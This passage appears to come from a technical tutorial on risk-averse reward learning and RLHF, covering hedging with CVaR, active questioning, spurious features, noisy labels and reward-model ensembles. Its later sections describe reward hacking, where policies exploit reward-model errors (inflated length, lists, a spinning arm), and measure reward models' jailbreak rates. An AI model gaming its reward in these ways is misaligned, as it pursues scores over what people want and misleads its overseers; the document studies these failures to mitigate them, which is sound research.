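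A similar error appeared in Beam Rider even when all runs had the same length. Over 2,000 steps, an agent trained on the true score earned 2,135.2 points, and one trained on the MAP reward earned 649.4. Yet the weaker agent's 5th-percentile predicted return under the posterior was 38.1, higher than the stronger agent's mean of 36.7. Training on a reward from the posterior tends to produce behaviour that is also overrated under similar hypotheses, so the 5th-percentile bound is least reliable for the policies a learner is most likely to check with it.

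### When asking beats hedging

Hedging selects the best policy given the current doubt, while a question can remove the doubt. Suppose the Pointmass robot must choose between crossing ten gray steps and taking a detour that costs 500. With the same five possible values for a gray step as before, the detour is better only if the value is −500, which has a probability of 5%. A user who reliably says which of the two routes is better therefore settles the choice:

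| Decision | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 50 | −5,000 |
| Detour | −500 | −500 |
| Ask, then choose | 275 | −500 |

Asking for another preference gives a higher mean reward than the bold choice and the same CVaR as the cautious one. No λ can achieve this without the answer, because λ only trades mean against CVaR. Even a risk-neutral user should be willing to give up as much as 225 in reward for the answer.

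A request for another preference has to separate hypotheses that favour different policies, and somebody has to be able to answer it. Another ranked run through the courtyard, with litter and paving in the usual proportion, would not separate them. Asking can also be dangerous if the robot has to perform the doubtful behaviour to show it to the user. Brown and colleagues could let an agent idle through an Atari game at no risk, but the owner of a physical robot would want a simulation or a description instead. Hedging remains useful when no answer can arrive in time.

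### Using risk to choose the question

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) use the tail of the posterior to decide what to ask. Their learner works as follows:

1. Sample reward hypotheses and find the best policy for the MAP reward.
2. For each state and each hypothesis, calculate the loss, which is how far this policy falls short of the best possible return from that state.
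3. Ask the user for the right action in the state where the 95th percentile of the loss is highest.
4. Update the posterior and repeat until the highest of these losses is below a chosen threshold.

Choosing questions by risk differs from asking wherever the learner is least sure what to do. In one grid, the robot can't avoid blue cells from any of the rightmost starting states. After a first question there, a method based on uncertainty about actions asked about another state next to blue. The risk-based method asked about a state next to yellow, because knowing the value of blue could not improve the policy where blue was unavoidable.

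On random 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, the risk-based questions reduced the loss faster than the uncertainty-based method or random questions. In a second version, the user marks the good and bad parts of a run the robot proposes. In this version, an older method that maximises information gain learned more per question, but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-based method. Random questions were nearly as good as risk-based ones in those grids because almost any state was informative. In a grid with a barrier, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

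In another simulation, a robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. From 50 random arrangements, it asked about the one where its placement might be furthest from the right spot. Over 100 trials, this led to smaller errors than asking about arrangements at random. The 95th-percentile bound stayed above the actual worst error and became tighter with each demonstration.

These questions elicit actions or critiques, but the same idea could be used to choose which runs to compare. Calculating the loss requires the best return under every hypothesis, which is infeasible to find in an Atari game. The tables above suggest a rule that needs less computation, which is to ask about the policies with the widest gap between mean and 5th-percentile return. The idle policy has the widest gap in Beam Rider and Seaquest, and the second widest in Breakout, after the strong policy.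 The rule fits these games in hindsight and nobody has tested it, but the spread of returns would have been more useful for choosing questions than for choosing a policy.

### Deciding when the learner has seen enough

A threshold on the loss needs meaningful units. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) divides the policy's loss under each hypothesis by the gap in return between the best policy and a random one. This normalised loss is 0 for a perfect policy and 1 for one that does no better than chance. It stays the same if a constant is added to every return or the units change, so it avoids the scaling problems of plain returns and baseline regret. The robot stops asking when the 95th percentile of the normalised loss is below a limit set by the user.

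In 5-by-5 grids with four features, the bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations, each a single correct action. Across two discrete environments, the robot was almost always right about whether it had seen enough demonstrations, and it needed at least 25% fewer than a method that held some back for validation. Letting the robot choose the states where it asked for demonstrations reduced the share of states it needed by a further 13%.

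Eleven people then taught the robot. It stopped after they had demonstrated 22% of the states in a grid, compared with 45% and 64% for two simpler stopping rules. Participants rated its policies somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In simulation, the method stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases as long as fewer than about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

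*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) aims for a different guarantee, a certified upper limit on the number of preferences the learner needs. It also considers false labels, which may come from mistakes, deliberate attacks or two runs that look alike.

A stopping test based on the posterior misses the same problems that hedging does. If every hypothesis rewards survival, as in Seaquest, an idle policy may seem nearly optimal and the learner may stop asking too soon. Trinh and colleagues also assume that the robot and the demonstrator use the same features, and the learner can be confident but wrong if they do not.

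### A feature that the learner doesn't have

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested a missing feature directly. A simulated robot arm carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. The labels depended on where the food went, but in one condition the reward model received no information about the food:

| Reward used to train the robot | Information about the food | True reward | Success rate |
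|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | Yes | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned from preferences | No | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True reward | No | 128.9 | 99.0% |

The last row shows that the robot can do the task without observing the food, but the reward model needs that information. Without it, the model rewarded closeness to the mouth, so the robot brought the spoon there and spilled the food on the way.

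No reward hypothesis could penalise spilling, so neither a different λ nor more labels would correct this. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) splits the error in a learned reward into two parts, one from the finite sample and one from errors in the learner's features. More preferences reduce only the first part.

With many preferences, a missing feature may show up as labels that no set of weights can fit, but with only a handful it usually won't. If three preferences have linearly independent feature differences, then for any combination of labels, some choice of three weights fits, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the features are complete. In 2020, Brown and colleagues listed detecting missing features as future work.

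The practical remedy is to ask people about features as well as runs. In another task, where a robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all the positions and forces involved, but it still failed to learn what counts as scratching. Performance rose sharply once they added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. Including a doubtful feature is safer when the prior can hold that feature's weight near zero, as in Merker and colleagues' method.

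### A feature that only seems to matter

The opposite mistake is to give weight to something that merely accompanied good behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

Tien and colleagues showed that such mistakes can survive a very large number of labels. They trained neural reward models on 52,326 error-free preferences and then trained robots on the learned rewards:

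| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. Joints moved slightly faster in the good training runs, so the model gave speed a small reward, and spinning produced far more speed than any training run. The feeding robot learned to reduce the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two agree when the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot moved towards the back of the patient's head.

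In all three tasks, the learned reward gave these failures a higher return than it gave the successful policies, so the problem lay in the rewards. In the litter-collecting experiment, by contrast, the baselines seem to have failed at their own objectives. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same mechanism with a reward that mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature. If the relation between the two changes after training, optimising this reward can lower the true acceptance rate even though it predicted the training labels well.

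Tien and colleagues used single reward networks, so they did not test hedging. Its value would depend on the kind of correlation. If two features always vary together, as litter and paving do in the courtyard, the posterior stays wide and a cautious learner can guard against either explanation. If the model can't express the true reward, more data can narrow the posterior around the best-fitting wrong reward. For example, a weighted sum that includes the signed distance but not the absolute distance cannot make the mouth the best place for the spoon, whatever its weights.

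Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with the feeding task, which needed the misleading input. Penalising behaviour unlike the training data didn't help either, because the agent learned to exploit errors in the penalty.

Asking for more preferences also helped less than in Breakout. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues ranked ten new runs from the latest policy, updated the reward and continued training the policy. Test error stayed very low, but performance remained poor. One important difference is that their policy kept optimising after each correction and could exploit new flaws in the reward, whereas the Breakout test only re-evaluated fixed policies.

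Episode length is a spurious feature that a designer can sometimes control. In one Space Invaders recording, a human player hid behind a barrier and never fired, scoring zero but lasting 938 steps. Its 5th percentile was 39.0, against 25.9 for a recording in which the player scored 315 points in 728 steps. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each, the hiding player's recording fell below the other, at 13.8 against 15.0. Comparing runs of equal length is reasonable when survival has no value in itself.

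### A slip of the finger and the wrong β

If β is too high, one mistaken label can dominate the posterior. Suppose the user in the earlier three-preference example accidentally reverses the second label, which compares twenty steps on white with twenty on gray. The table compares the intended reward, with weights (0, 0.5, 0.5) on GRAY, WHITE and TRASH, with (0.1, 0, 0.9), which slightly favours gray:

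| Assumption about mistakes | Likelihood of the intended reward | Likelihood of the gray-favouring reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.00004 | 0.74 | About 18,000 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| β = 1, and 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.08 | 0.56 | 7 |

At β = 1, the intended reward has almost no probability in the posterior, so hedging across the samples will not protect the learner against the mistake. Allowing for random slips, as in the last row, keeps the intended reward plausible without treating every label as weak evidence.

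Small amounts of noise can matter even in large datasets. Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model and got fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. The reward models remained accurate on new pairs, but the robots trained on them did much worse. Adding more noisy preferences seemed to make the results worse.

One response is to estimate the judge's reliability, for which Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage before teaching begins. With only a few preferences, asking the same question twice is an easy check, though it will not catch a consistent bias. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops posterior-sampling methods that model each rater's competence, and includes tests in which the assumed competence is wrong.

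The form of the likelihood may also be wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that someone who follows the related Boltzmann model exactly must estimate the value of every action perfectly, which conflicts with the idea that people have limited abilities. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that try to make people's judgements fit a model by training them or rewording the question. The models include one in which people compare the rewards in each run and one in which they compare regret. Such training could make labels easier to interpret, but a designer should check that it changes how people express their preferences and not what they want.

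A wrong prior is harder to notice, because a few preferences may never contradict it. Brown and colleagues mention Bayesian techniques that reduce the harm from misspecified priors, but BROIL takes its distribution over rewards as given. The simplest check is to repeat the planning with several defensible priors. If the chosen policy changes, the preferences are not enough to determine it, and the learner should ask about the behaviour on which the policies differ.

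### Too few samples and too much caution

Twenty independent samples, the number Javed and colleagues used, often include none from the worst 5% of the posterior. Reducing the chance of this to 5% takes 59 samples, or 299 for the worst 1%. Trinh and colleagues correct for this by choosing a lower return from the sorted list. With 9,750 independent samples, this means taking roughly the 452nd-lowest return instead of the 488th. Samples from a random walk are not independent, so the effective number is smaller, but drawing more requires nothing from the user.

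A posterior can also be accurate but so wide that every ambitious policy looks dangerous. In Breakout, a learner with λ = 0 chooses snapshot D, which scores about a tenth as much as the strong policy. Baseline regret gives the learner a better fallback, because imitating the demonstrator has zero risk under that measure. Doing nothing is not always safe, as the idle policy's 5th percentile in Beam Rider shows.

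### Choosing λ without the true reward

Brown and colleagues treat λ as a measure of the user's risk tolerance and let the user choose it. The Atari figures show that this choice matters. With the 5th percentile in place of CVaR, any λ between about 0.87 and 0.97 would have selected the highest-scoring of the listed policies in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders. In Seaquest, every λ would have selected the idle policy. This range suggests that mild caution can be useful, but only someone who already knew the true scores could have found the range.

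A user may find it easier to set a floor than a weight. The learner would then maximise the mean among policies whose CVaR is above the floor. With baseline regret, a floor of zero means roughly matching the demonstrator even in the bad cases. However, a floor does not correct a bad posterior. In Breakout, a floor of zero on the 5th percentile of the plain return would have excluded the strong policy and selected the idle one, which had the highest mean among the remaining policies.

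It may be better to train policies at several values of λ, show the user a run from each and ask which is best. The user then doesn't have to express an attitude to risk as a number, and would notice that one of the Breakout policies never releases the ball. The answer is also a new preference, so the learner should use it to update the posterior and plan again instead of just keeping the λ of the chosen run. Training several policies takes more computation, and a few runs are unlikely to include a rare disaster. The user still has to decide how much average return to give up to guard against harms that don't appear in the runs.

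## Hedging with neural reward models and language models

Chatbot developers also learn rewards from comparisons, but they collect far more of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use the Bradley-Terry likelihood to train a neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then train the language model, which is the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, draws n responses from it and returns the highest-scoring one.

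In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used a dataset with 92,858 training comparisons between summaries, about 31,000 times as many as the three in TrashBot. They estimate that one person working full-time would need over four years to make 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each.

With this much data, reward models agree closely about text that resembles the training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, for each of three tasks and three model sizes. Accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points across the 25 models. The models disagreed much more about unfamiliar text. As optimisation raises the policy's score, it moves responses away from the ones people compared and towards unfamiliar ones that the reward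 model overrates. Eventually quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Three preferences are too few to determine which features made the better runs better, so results with large datasets are weak evidence about hedging with a handful of labels.

### An ensemble in place of a posterior

For networks of this size, researchers usually train an ensemble of a few reward models and treat each as a reward hypothesis. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k that k models give to one response:

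- the mean, (1/k) Σ r_i;
- the worst case, min r_i;
- the mean minus a constant times the variance of the scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues also subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance. If the scores are normally distributed, their CVaR is the mean minus κ standard deviations, where κ is 1.75 at α = 0.90. Subtracting one standard deviation is then the same as the soft-robust objective with λ ≈ 0.43. The minimum of five equally weighted scores is their CVaR at any α of 0.8 or more, so it corresponds to λ = 0.

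These rules can disagree, as this constructed example with five reward models shows:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Soft-robust, λ = 0.5, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

Every model scores C at least as high as A, yet the variance penalty puts C below A because it penalizes unusually high scores as well as low ones. This may be useful if a lone high score is probably an error, but it is not the same as guarding against bad cases. The penalty's weight relative to the mean also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance.

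The soft-robust objective averages each hypothesis's rewards over situations before singling out the bad hypotheses, whereas Coste and colleagues take the minimum across models separately for each response. Suppose one model scores a policy's answers to two prompts at 4 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 4. Each model's average is 2, so the policy's worst average is 2, but the minimum for each answer is 0. Hedging response by response is therefore at least as cautious as hedging over the whole policy, and often much more so.

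The zero point is a problem here too, because adding a constant to a model's scores for every response to one prompt changes none of its predicted preferences. If one of the five models scored every response to a prompt 100 points lower than the others did, the minimum would always be that model's score and the other four would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an extra training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero.

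### Learning when to ask for help

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tested hedging with an ensemble of 2,000 small networks trained to predict rewards on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and an eleventh action, asking for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed the learner pictures of clothing and letters, for which it had no reward data.

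Their learner used a k-of-N objective, which improves the policy under the k worst of N sampled networks. Planning with 1-of-20 roughly corresponds to maximising CVaR at α = 0.95.

| Planning method | Asked for help on clothing | Asked for help on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, one image at a time | About 2% | About 1% |
| 1-of-20, one image at a time | 89% | 68% |
| 1-of-20, all images together | 29% | 6% |

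The cautious learner still labelled nearly all the familiar digits correctly. Its behaviour on new images depended greatly on whether it chose the worst network separately for each image or once for the whole set. With a single choice, much of the disagreement between networks averages out over the 10,000 images, because a network that predicts a low reward for guessing on one image of a boot may predict a high reward on the next.

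In a driving task, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training and then on the road in the test. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had generalized the penalty for hitting obstacles from the ditches to the road, which gave the learner a reason to avoid obstacles there.

The learner also needed enough data to become cautious. When the networks trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, planning for worse cases did not make the learner ask for help more often, because the networks had not learned that asking always gives about the same reward. Planning for worse cases increased requests for help more with 10% of the digits than with all of them. A hedging learner needs some option whose reward it knows well, and three preferences may not supply one. With baseline regret, that option is copying the demonstrator.

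### Comparing the hedge with the mean

Coste and colleagues studied over-optimisation using a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a simulated judge. The judge labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, used them to optimise a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and scored the results with the judge.

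In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ensemble rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Most of the benefit came from using an ensemble, whichever rule combined the scores. Hedging made a visible difference with noisy labels, where using the mean led to over-optimisation but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

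Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with human labels. The table gives the share of prompts on which best-of-n sampling improved on the original policy's response, according to a larger reward model trained on the same labels. The reward models used to select the responses each had 3 billion parameters, and each ensemble contained five of them.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, n = 64 | Assistant replies, n = 32 |
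|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pre-training seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pre-training seeds, mean − standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pre-training seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

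The mean did best in every group, although the hedged rules were slightly ahead on summaries when the reward models were smallest. In reinforcement learning, neither the mean nor the mean minus the standard deviation was consistently better.

The two studies are compatible if hedging helps mainly when reward models are weak, labels are noisy and optimisation is intense. Choosing the best of 12,500 responses gives a policy many more chances to exploit one faulty model than choosing the best of 64. Nobody varied all three conditions in one experiment, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

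Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, used the objective closest to the soft-robust one:

λ × (score from the nominal reward) + (1 − λ) × (lowest score).

Their reward model has one shared network with five output heads, each of which gives a mean and a standard deviation. The nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation, so λ = 1 is ordinary training on a single reward and not on the ensemble's average. They trained Llama 3 8B for 800 steps at six values of λ and tested it on 16 benchmarks. Averaging their published accuracies on the 15 benchmarks scored by accuracy gives these gains over the starting model:

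| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Yan and colleagues report that λ = 0.4 improved accuracy by 2.42% over λ = 1. That figure appears to be a relative change, since the average difference is about 1.1 percentage points. Nearly a third of that difference comes from one mathematics test. Any λ of 0.6 or less did about equally well. The benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which the reward model was not trained to predict.

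In a separate comparison, λ = 0.6 beat the mean of the heads on most of the benchmarks where training had a significant effect. This is some evidence for hedging over averaging, but part of the gain may come from weaker training. Yan and colleagues point out that taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards, which brings training closer to the case where every response gets the same reward and the policy doesn't change. When they replaced all the scores with random numbers, the policy deteriorated less if it trained on the lowest of the five. The minimum of five independent draws from a bell curve varies about two thirds as much as one draw, so shrinking a single reward by a third would be a useful control.

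### Why ensemble members share errors

Hedging over an ensemble works only if its members disagree where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this in 2022 by fine-tuning copies of one pre-trained language model, giving each copy a new random final layer and a different random half of the data. They took the labels from another reward model, so they knew the exact probability of each label. The rank correlation between the variance among the copies and their error was only 0.25 for 3 copies and 0.36 for 42.

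The variance also did not help in choosing which comparisons to collect. With 4,096 human labels, choosing the pairs that the copies disagreed about most produced a reward model no more accurate than choosing pairs at random. An earlier study had found a similar method useful in about three quarters of its game and simulated robot tasks. Gleave and Irving suspected that their copies were too alike because they all started from the same pre-trained model, whereas most earlier researchers studying uncertainty trained their networks from scratch.

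Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion by pre-training five models from scratch at each size. The seeds controlled the initial weights and the sample of pre-training text. They fine-tuned each one five times, let one reward model choose the best of 64 summaries, and asked how the other models scored its choices. At the largest size, the average scores were:

| Model giving the score | Average score |
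|---|---|
| The model that chose the summaries | 2.88 |
| Models from the same pre-training run | 2.63 |
| Models from other pre-training runs | 2.35 |

Models from the same pre-training run shared about half of the overrating found by checking against models from other runs. This explains why ensembles with different pre-training seeds did better in the best-of-n comparison. It also means an ensemble of fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model gives a misleadingly narrow distribution over rewards.

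Reward models in an ensemble still shared some errors when they were pre-trained independently, because they all learned from the same labels with the same method. In the assistant data, about 8% of preferred responses and about 8% of rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with such an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, much as every reward hypothesis in Seaquest rewarded survival.

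Eisenstein and colleagues think that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, if every model in an ensemble extrapolates a slight preference for length among ordinary summaries, they will all give very long summaries a large reward.

Pre-training several language models takes so much computation that later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output heads performed about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other approaches, including small trainable adapters on a shared model and averaging the weights of several reward models. Sharing more of the network makes these methods practical, but it also makes the members more likely to make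 the same mistakes. As in Bayesian REX, output heads on a shared network cannot capture uncertainty about a feature that the network has not encoded.

*RewardUQ* (2026), the most recent comparison of common ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, found that a model's size and initialisation had the most meaningful effect on performance. This supports the emphasis on starting points. The comparison measured the reward models' accuracy and calibration, which is relevant to hedging but does not establish which objective produces the best policy.

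### Staying close to a reference policy

RLHF usually includes a separate safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The policy maximises

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed. In this formula β has nothing to do with the inverse temperature in the Bradley-Terry model.

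Baseline regret also compares a policy with a reference, but it measures the difference in reward instead of behaviour. Suppose the original model begins half its replies with "Yes" and half with "Sure", and the new one always begins with "Yes". This adds 0.69 to the KL divergence but leaves the baseline regret at zero if every hypothesis rewards both openings equally. Suppose instead that the new model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 replies, up from once in 1,000. This adds only 0.014 to the KL divergence, but it lowers the baseline regret by 4.5 under a hypothesis that gives the dangerous answer a reward of −500 and all other answers zero.

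The KL penalty is the same under every reward hypothesis, so it does not affect which hypothesis is worst for a policy. It also discourages changes that score as improvements under every hypothesis. This is a drawback when the hypotheses are right, but it helps when they share an error. If all the reward models overrate lists, baseline regret will favour lists, whereas the KL penalty still limits how far the policy can move towards them.

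The two safeguards worked best together in Coste and colleagues' experiments. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the minimum and the variance penalty both prevented over-optimisation with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, and its performance suffered significantly.

Pessimistic preference optimisation can combine a reference policy with uncertainty about the reward. It constructs a set of rewards that fit the comparisons and maximises the policy's advantage over the reference under the worst reward in the set. For a linear reward with estimated weights ŵ and an elliptical set of plausible weights, the worst advantage is

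ŵ·Δ − c √(Δᵀ Σ Δ),

where Δ is the difference in average features between the policy and the reference, Σ describes the uncertainty in the weights, and c sets the size of the set. The penalty is large only when the policy departs from the reference in a direction that the data leave uncertain. If the posterior over the weights is Gaussian with covariance Σ, this is exactly the CVaR of baseline regret with c = κ. Eisenstein and colleagues object that analytically computed sets of this kind cover only the uncertainty from having a finite sample of comparisons. They don't cover errors in the features that the reward model inherited from pre-training.

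### When people disagree

An ensemble represents uncertainty about one reward function, but labels from many people may not reflect a single reward function, because the judges want different things. In an agreement test by Yan and colleagues, expert and outside annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs of responses. They gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, and in the rest one group saw a tie.

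Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat such differences as hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes the response 1 point worse for the 80% of users who don't need it and 10 points better for the other 20%. The average effect is +1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

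They proved that when standard preference learning pools such labels, it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. In the grant example, the reward model would learn to favor responses that omit the information. Five models trained on the same pooled labels would all learn this preference, so an ensemble of them would show almost no disagreement even though one user in five strongly objects.

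Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that response a beats response b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a list of possible scores. A cautious system can then rank responses by a low percentile of the distribution.

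Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model information about which was which. They also collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs for which the reward model scores the harmful response above the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary response pairs for which it gives the higher score to the response people judged more helpful.

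| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, without caution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For both distributional models, caution substantially reduced the jailbreak rate and had little or no effect on helpfulness accuracy. The comparison is clean because the cautious and neutral versions use the same trained model. However, the comparison only tests how reward models rank existing responses, not what a policy would write after training on those rewards. The learned spread also depends on the model's assumptions, because preferences alone do not determine it.

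The meaning of a low percentile depends on where the spread comes from. Suppose a chatbot gives the same advice to 1,000 users, and the reward distribution puts 90% probability on a score of +1 and 10% on −5. If the spread represents uncertainty about a reward that all users share, there is a 10% chance that the advice harms all 1,000. If it represents disagreement among users, the advice certainly harms about 100 of them. The mean and CVaR are the same in both cases. More labels can settle whether the advice harms everyone, but they cannot resolve a disagreement among users. Asking users about their circumstances might let the chatbot give them different advice.

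Hedging against disagreement also means deciding whose preferences should count. Optimizing a low percentile protects a minority that the average would overrule, such as the students who need the grant. It also gives a near-veto to anyone with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. To separate disagreement from ignorance, a designer could train several distributional models on different samples of the data. Differences between the models' means would indicate ignorance, and the spread within each model would indicate disagreement. The designer could then hedge against ignorance without hedging equally against disagreement, but would still miss errors that all the models share.
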